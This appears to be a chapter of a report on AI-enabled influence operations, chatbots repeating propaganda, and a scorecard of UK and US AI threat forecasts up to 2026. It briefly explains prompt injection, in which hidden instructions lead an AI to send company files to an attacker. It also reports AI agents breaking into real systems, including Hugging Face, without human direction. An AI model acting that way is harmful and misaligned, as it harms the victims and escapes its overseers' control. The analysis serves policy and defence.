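In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, on 8 October 2026, OpenAI described two operations, which it called "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines", that had used ChatGPT. Both had found ways to reach audiences that others had built.

Dark Clark, an influence operation run from Russia, tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to interfere in the politics of countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators used the false name Mia Clark to set up a research organisation, the Social Research Center, and hired local researchers, who apparently did not know who they were working for. According to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, the centre published more than 60 articles. Much of this was the employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT to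 translate and edit, write reports for their superiors, forge documents and script fake recordings.

In Peru, the operators posed as education officials and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom Moscow uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The operators reported that some schools complied and sent photographs. Stories about the events then appeared in Peruvian and Polish media, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one of them.

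Bogus Bylines, an influence operation from Iran, used seven fake journalists to pitch articles about the US-Iran conflict to real publications. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of them between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though that doesn't show how many people read the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which received few likes or replies.

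OpenAI rates such operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), a Category 1 campaign stays within one community or platform, while a Category 6 campaign leads to a policy response or to action such as violence.

| Operation | First reported by OpenAI | Category |
|---|---|---|
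| Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | May 2024 | 2 or lower |
| Stop News (Russia) | October 2024 | 3 |
| International Burke Institute, a fake think tank (Russia) | August 2026 | Low 3 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments (Iran) | October 2026 | 2 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles (Iran) | October 2026 | 4 |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | October 2026 | 5 |

CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* gives the rating for the fake think tank, and Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* gives the October ratings. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, Dark Clark was the first operation to reach Category 5 since OpenAI began publishing these reports, because politicians in several countries had commented on its claims.

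The ratings have risen, but better models don't explain the increase well. Dark Clark's most elaborate front depended on paid researchers, and its Peruvian campaign depended on schools and newspapers. The Iranian operators placed six or seven articles a month, a number one fluent English writer could have produced. Their easiest use of AI, the mass comments, had the least reach. OpenAI found that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier.

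OpenAI also found signs of a link between Dark Clark and a group reported to be the successor to Prigozhin's influence operations. If the link is real, some of the Internet Research Agency's successors still thought it worth paying people in 2026, even though they could have generated almost unlimited text for very little money.

Influence operations that need a lot of content may gain more from generative models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) describes how Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-generated pictures and videos that exaggerated Iran's military strength during its conflict with the United States and Israel. In a fast-moving war, people look for footage before journalists can check it, so an operation has less trouble than usual getting attention.

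### Propaganda for chatbots to repeat

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots. A propagandist could reach them by publishing material that the chatbots find or learn from. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, seems suited to this because it publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33 per cent of their 450 answers, corrected them in 48 per cent and gave no real answer in the rest.

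*LLM grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov and colleagues, 2025) found a much lower rate. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5 per cent repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, mostly with a warning that the claim was disputed. The chatbots referred to these sites mainly on obscure subjects that reliable outlets had not covered, so a search turned up little else.

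The questions probably explain much of the difference. NewsGuard included leading questions and requests from someone who wanted to spread the claim, so the lower rate is a better guide to normal use than its 33 per cent, although four chatbots and 416 answers are a small sample. AI companies have since replaced all these models, and the rates may have risen or fallen.

Even a low rate of false answers could matter if they are concentrated on new events. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a story is true may accept the reply, which is different from being argued out of an opinion, so the experiment by Velez and colleagues doesn't settle how much harm such answers do.

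A Russian campaign called Operation Overload tries to use fact-checkers in a similar way. It emails its own fakes to hundreds of media and fact-checking organisations and asks them to investigate, according to RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. Even an article that debunks a fake shows it to more people.

### Detection and account removal

A correction helps only the people who read it and accept it, so most defences try to stop propaganda before people believe it.

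Careless operators are easy to catch. DCWeekly published its instructions to the language model, and *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) used leaked instructions and repeated wording to show that a language model had written the articles in another campaign. A more careful operator could remove both with a simple check before publishing. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), which studied Taiwan and India, found that AI was already useful for evading human and automated detection and for working across languages.

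AI companies can also read what operators ask their models to do. OpenAI could see Dark Clark's reports to its superiors, which no outside researcher could have got from the published articles. As with hacking, companies lose this advantage when an operator uses an open model.

Removing accounts has limited effect. Similar sites posing as local newspapers in American cities appeared within months of DCWeekly's exposure. Stop News was still active in August 2025, ten months after OpenAI first reported on it. Operators can use language models to fill a new website with articles in a day, but the models can't give it readers, so operators still lose any following they had built up when they are removed.

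Researchers found that Bluesky had suspended 65 per cent of Operation Overload's fake accounts, while X had taken minimal action. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have all cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence operations. The 2026 US threat assessment left out disinformation.

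### Labels and chatbots that correct false beliefs

Labelling text as AI-generated seems to do little once someone is reading it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such labels have not been found to make messages less persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), warning people that a chatbot would try to change their mind did not detectably weaken the chatbot's effect on their belief in a conspiracy theory. A label might still help by discouraging people from starting the conversation. Teaching people about AI may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short lesson gave some protection.

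Chatbots can also be used for defence. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes tests of DebunkBot on 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. The researchers found that it could counter such theories while they were still new and reliable information was scarce. Such chatbots change beliefs mostly by presenting facts. In *Just the Facts*, a chatbot that gave relevant evidence without trying to persuade reduced belief by about 12 points, while one that had to persuade without evidence did much worse.

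Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that the same method can raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. They had models argue for or against a theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Participants trusted AI more after a model had misled them than after one had corrected them.

Defenders had some advantages. A later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments, and telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Debunking also considerably improved the mock social media posts people wrote afterwards, while the false arguments had little effect on the posts.

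The people who most need a debunking chatbot may not want to talk to it, and a propagandist's chatbot has the same problem. If the chatbots people already use answer accurately by default, they correct false beliefs without anyone having to seek out a debunking service. This gives the large AI companies more influence than propagandists, or governments without a popular chatbot of their own, over whether chatbots mostly spread false beliefs or correct them.

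### Why success is hard to measure

The people running an influence operation may not know what it achieved, whereas hackers know at once whether an exploit has worked, and investigators can often find traces of it later. Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for even though they had not been involved. Internal reports used misleading calculations to make the campaigns look more effective than they were, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. A defender who stole these reports could easily overestimate the threat.

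Reach is easier to count than influence, but it is a poor substitute for it. The Breakout Scale can show that a politician commented on a story, but not whether any voter believed it. Changes in opinion are also a poor guide to changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues point to evidence that a conversation's effects on behaviour can be unrelated to its effects on attitudes.

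Researchers need very large surveys to detect small effects of propaganda. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 21-point difference on an evenly split yes-or-no question, they need about 90 people who saw the propaganda and 90 who did not. For a 1-point difference, they need about 40,000 in each group. The groups must also be alike in other respects. This is hard to arrange outside an experiment because people who see a lot of propaganda often already held views similar to those it promotes.

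In Peru, investigators could confirm that the articles about the school events had appeared and that a Polish politician had responded. Finding out whether Peruvians or Poles thought less of Ukraine as a result would have required surveying many of them before and after the emails went out.

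## Official threat assessments from 2023 to 2026, checked against events

Since 2023, the British and American governments have published several assessments of what generative models would add to threats. Officials had to make these judgements before there was much evidence, but enough time has passed to check some of them.

### The first forecasts

The UK government published *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched. The government expected generative models to amplify existing risks more than create new ones, with most of the harm coming from digital crimes such as hacking, fraud and impersonation. It said less skilled attackers would almost certainly become able to carry out attacks that had been beyond them. It also warned that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge, but this forecast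 was so broad that it was unlikely to be wrong.

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, estimates how much AI would help three groups of attackers over two years. Novices would gain most in phishing and other tricks for getting people's passwords. Highly capable states would also gain there, and possibly in writing malicious software. The NCSC expected little help with moving through a network after breaking in, with "minimal uplift" for states and organised criminals and none for novices. The labels are easy to misread because plain "uplift" is more than "moderate uplift" on the NCSC's scale.

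The NCSC assumed in its estimates that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", such as a system that could outdo people at most intellectual tasks. It also expected defenders' use of AI to offset part of the threat, but said more research was needed to work out how much.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) looked three years ahead. The committee thought the most immediate security risks came from making existing malicious activity easier and cheaper. It defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage, and considered one "not likely" in that period, though it could not rule one out. The committee members, who heard 41 expert witnesses, are politicians rather than intelligence analysts, so their "not likely" does not correspond to a band on the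 probability yardstick.

When the NCSC updated its assessment in May 2025, it dropped the estimates for each group and the assumption about breakthroughs, and wrote that "technical surprise is likely". It also covered a danger that the 2024 assessment had set aside, that attackers could get into an organisation through the AI systems it had connected to its network.

### The record by December 2026

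The table also includes an American judgement from March 2026, when Gabbard told a House committee that AI would "likely accelerate" threats in cyberspace (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026).

| Judgement | Likelihood term | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, October 2023: less skilled attackers manage attacks that were beyond them, by 2025 | Almost certain | In August 2025 Anthropic reported a ransomware seller who seemed unable to write the software without Claude | Held |
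| NCSC, January 2024: AI increases the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years | Almost certain | Many attackers used AI, but counts of serious incidents rose and then fell | Cannot be scored |
| NCSC, January 2024: attackers achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | No public case from before 2025 | Held |
| NCSC, January 2024: AI adds little to moving through a network, over two years | None given | GTG-1002 had Claude do much of this work in September 2025 | Probably failed |
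| House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, February 2024: a catastrophe within three years | "Not likely" | None so far | Cannot be scored until February 2027 |
| NCSC, May 2025: finding and exploiting software flaws is AI's most significant cyber development by 2027 | Highly likely | Mythos Preview, and a criminal zero-day that Google linked to AI | Held so far |
| NCSC, May 2025: AI improves existing methods rather than creating new ones, to 2027 | Highly likely | By November 2026 the NCSC had seen no new class of attack | Held so far, on the NCSC's own evidence |
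| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | No public case by a hostile actor, but AI agents under test broke into real systems | Cannot be scored yet |
| NCSC, May 2025: everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Held so far |
| Gabbard, March 2026: AI accelerates cyber threats | Likely | More reports of AI-assisted attacks, but no agreed measure of their pace | Cannot be scored |

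The forecast about software flaws was the most useful of these. The NCSC made it 11 months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so an organisation that took it seriously would have started clearing its backlog of patches in good time. Most of the evidence for the forecast still comes from laboratories and defenders rather than real attacks.

The NCSC's estimate for moving through networks is the most clearly wrong, because GTG-1002's campaign fell within the two-year period. But nobody has measured how much time Claude saved the group at this step. Few of the banned accounts that Anthropic later studied had used AI for it, so the NCSC may have been wrong only about the most capable attackers.

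One measure of whether attacks became more frequent is the NCSC's count of "nationally significant" incidents, which rose and then fell. In its 2025 review, the NCSC put 204 of 429 incidents in this category, up from 89 a year earlier, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office. In the year to August 2026, the count was 80 out of 337 incidents in which the NCSC gave support, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026).

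These figures are hard to reconcile with an April 2026 statement by the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, who called the number of incidents "fairly steady" compared with the 204, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. At that rate there would have been about 120 in the seven months to the end of March, more than the total of 80 for the whole year. The NCSC may have changed what it counts as nationally significant, or Horne may have meant incidents of every kind. Either way, the fall from 204 to 80 is poor evidence that attacks declined, and the earlier rise from 89 is poor evidence that AI increased them. None of the figures separates attacks that used AI from those that did not.

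### Why one event does not refute "unlikely"

Six months after the NCSC called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027, Anthropic revealed GTG-1002's campaign. People still made the critical decisions in that campaign, so it did not contradict the NCSC's judgement. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads with advisers from more than 30 countries, found no reported attack that was autonomous from beginning to end. The report also stated that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI.

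The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to judge against the NCSC's forecast. It may literally have been a fully automated advanced attack, since no human directed OpenAI's agents to attack the company. But the NCSC was writing about hostile attackers, who it thought would need to "remain in the loop", and this incident involved none. The break-in is stronger evidence against the NCSC's view of what the technology could do than against its forecast.

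The deadline is also unclear. "To 2027" could mean until the start or the end of that year, a difference of 12 months in a field where models improve within weeks.

If a hostile state did carry out such an attack before the deadline, it would be a surprise but would not refute the NCSC's forecast, because "unlikely" means roughly a 30 per cent chance. Suppose a rival forecaster had put the chance at 60 per cent, twice as high. Someone who had trusted both equally should then favour the rival by two to one. That is a modest shift, and if no attack happened, the same person should favour the NCSC by almost as much, 70 to 40.

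A single event can be more informative about a forecast when the forecast is more extreme. If the NCSC had called the attack a "remote chance", at 5 per cent, the rival's forecast would have given it 12 times that probability, and one attack would have been far stronger evidence for the rival's forecast over the NCSC's.

A set of forecasts is a better test than a single one only if they are independent. Those in the table are not, because a sudden improvement in models would affect nearly all of them at once. An assessor who underestimates the pace of progress can get ten judgements wrong for that one reason.

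Assessors can also build a good record by predicting what everyone already expects. Of the NCSC's six key judgements in May 2025, five include the words "almost certainly". One of those five is that poor security will give attackers more opportunity to misuse AI systems. Such judgements may help persuade a company's board to spend money, but they are weak evidence of the assessor's skill when they come true. The NCSC took a greater risk when it ranked the use of AI on software flaws above all other uses of AI in hacking.

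### Has AI created new kinds of attack?

In January 2024, the NCSC expected the threat to come from the "evolution and enhancement" of existing methods. It repeated this assessment in May 2025, and HSToday reports that its annual review later that year reached the same conclusion. In November 2026, according to techUK, the NCSC added evidence from attacks it had observed.

That evidence is limited because investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, especially if the attacker ran an open model or removed the kind of oddities that revealed AI use in the criminals' zero-day. The NCSC's sample therefore probably over-represents careless attackers and familiar methods.

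The result also depends on what counts as a new class. Ukrainian authorities identified malware called LameHug, linked to the Russian group APT28, that used a language model to generate its attack commands. This could count as a new method or as a new way of writing the same commands.

Attacks on AI systems are a better candidate for a new method. The NCSC's assessment of May 2025 describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email. If the system has access to a company's files, it may follow the instructions and send the attacker those files. The NCSC called this an "additional threat vector" and thought attackers would almost certainly exploit it. Its claim that AI creates no new methods therefore applies to attackers who use AI as a tool, and not to the new openings that victims can create when they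 install AI.

### How a forecast changes on its way to readers

In the annual review of November 2026, the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. The NCSC also considers it highly likely that Russia and China will use AI more routinely in cyber operations.

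techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* weakens the first of these to "will likely", which is one band lower on the probability yardstick. It restates the second as an expectation that states "will be able to use AI" by 2028, though several were already doing so in 2025. Eastern Eye's headline overstates the threat, because an attack that uses AI-written software might close one clinic's booking system for a day without crippling any hospital.

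Anyone who scores these forecasts in 2028 will need the NCSC's own wording and a definition of "AI-powered". Criminals already use models to write ordinary programs, so if the term covers any malicious software that a model helped to write, the forecast is very unlikely to be wrong.

### What entered and left the American assessments

US intelligence agencies publish an Annual Threat Assessment each March, mainly about the year ahead. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares three of them. In 2024 the agencies warned that authoritarian governments might use AI to produce fake content, and that governments would likely use generative AI against their critics abroad. At that year's hearing, Brett Holmgren, then the State Department's intelligence chief, said generative AI would make election interference possible for actors with fewer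 resources.

The 2025 assessment mentioned Russian deepfakes but focused more on Russia's use of AI against drones and China's plan to become the leading AI power by 2030. AI was far more prominent in the 2026 assessment, which BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) identifies as the first edition with a section on technology. The agencies acknowledged that AI had influenced targeting in recent conflicts, which fits the accounts of Maven's use. Yet Defense One found no meaningful mention of the use of AI for disinformation or election interference. Gabbard did not cover this in her statement to the House either, although she did discuss propaganda by Islamist terrorist groups.

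An analyst could reasonably have ranked influence operations well below hacking on technical grounds, and given them less space. By March 2026 OpenAI had not placed any of the operations it had exposed above Category 3 on its six-point scale of reach, and research on earlier campaigns had found little effect on opinion. But an assessor who thinks a threat has shrunk would normally say so and give a likelihood. The NCSC also left influence operations out of its May 2025 assessment, but it told readers that they were outside its scope.

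The new layout may have contributed, because a Russian influence campaign no longer had an obvious place in the report. The US Intelligence Community's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) has separate chapters on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, where analysts could describe everything a country was doing. The 2026 edition has three parts, which *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) lists as homeland, technological challenges and diverse threat vectors.

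The layout was a political choice. Gabbard told the House committee that it followed the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy. The Trump administration had also closed a State Department office that worked on foreign disinformation, and many Republicans saw such work as censorship of Americans. In the assessment's foreword, Gabbard's office warned against assuming that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States (ODNI, 2026).

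Politics explains the silence better than a change in the evidence does, because the evidence had changed little since 2024, when officials discussed the subject at length. But no public document shows that anyone ordered the subject's removal. The two explanations overlap, because a government that closes the offices tracking foreign propaganda will have less evidence of it to report. Seven months after the hearing, OpenAI exposed Dark Clark, a Russian operation in Latin America. When Gabbard discussed Russia's aims in the region, she had mentioned only its ties with Cuba and Nicaragua and its general economic, political and military engagement.

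Vague wording is also a problem. The National Interest (2026) praised the 2026 assessment's analysis of the cyber landscape but complained that it hedged on specific ongoing operations. Gabbard did cite a data extortion campaign in August 2025 against governments, health services and religious institutions. Defense One's account of the Senate hearing described the campaign as China-run, but Gabbard's House statement the next day attributed it only to "cyber actors". The victims match those in a case that Anthropic had blamed on a criminal. Evidence of Chinese involvement would make the case much more important, but the statement doesn't make clear whether the agencies have any.

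British policy now addresses uncontrolled AI bots, which the earlier assessments barely considered. The UK government has committed £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit that will monitor and respond to them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. The government announced the money in October 2026, after several companies' models had broken into real systems during tests that summer.

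### Biological weapons and the trial with 153 novices

For biological weapons, researchers have measured uplift in a controlled trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. A random half could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet.

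The models made no significant difference. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the whole set, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, only five more people out of about 76 would have finished, and a trial of this size would probably not have detected the difference. The trial also did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who start from a much higher baseline.

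The *International AI Safety Report* notes that several AI companies were already adding safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. This is compatible with the trial's result, since a test can fail to rule out such help without showing that it exists.

Models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached the lower of the company's two danger thresholds, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that Anthropic's tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Hong's trial can't show whether these judgements are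 right, because it used models more than a year older.

### Is "the same methods, only faster" reassuring?

Getting written answers faster may not give a novice in a laboratory the practical skill they need. Many hackers, however, were limited by the number of people they had, and working faster removes that limit. The NCSC's finding that AI has not created new classes of attack is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Horne made this point himself in November 2026, when he warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents because attackers could now find and exploit old weaknesses "at a scale that was once unimaginable".

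ITPro reports that the security company CrowdStrike found a China-linked group called Vapor Panda had used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days, or about 18 a day. If a group attacked only British organisations at that pace, and one attack in ten caused a serious incident, there would be nearly two serious incidents a day. The NCSC currently supports victims in fewer than one a day. At that rate, the country would run out of experts to help victims even if the attackers used only familiar methods.

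Faster analysis can also change which data is worth stealing. A spy reading one email a minute, eight hours a day, would need about nine working years to get through a million emails. Intelligence services therefore used to concentrate on a few important mailboxes, which gave less important people some protection. A model can sort all million in a day or so, which makes the mailboxes of junior staff and small suppliers worth stealing too. The NCSC anticipated this in January 2024, when it wrote that faster analysis of stolen data would almost certainly make attacks more damaging.

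In the NCSC's 2026 review, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: a flaw in a system open to the internet, a phishing email, a misused account or a remote access service. This is reassuring for defenders, because companies already know how to protect against all four.

Defenders have to work faster, and they can use AI to work at a larger scale. In a pilot called Project DROMOS, the NCSC used leading models to search government code for vulnerabilities and found hundreds of potential problems, according to techUK. Government programmers then have to check each one and fix those that are real.
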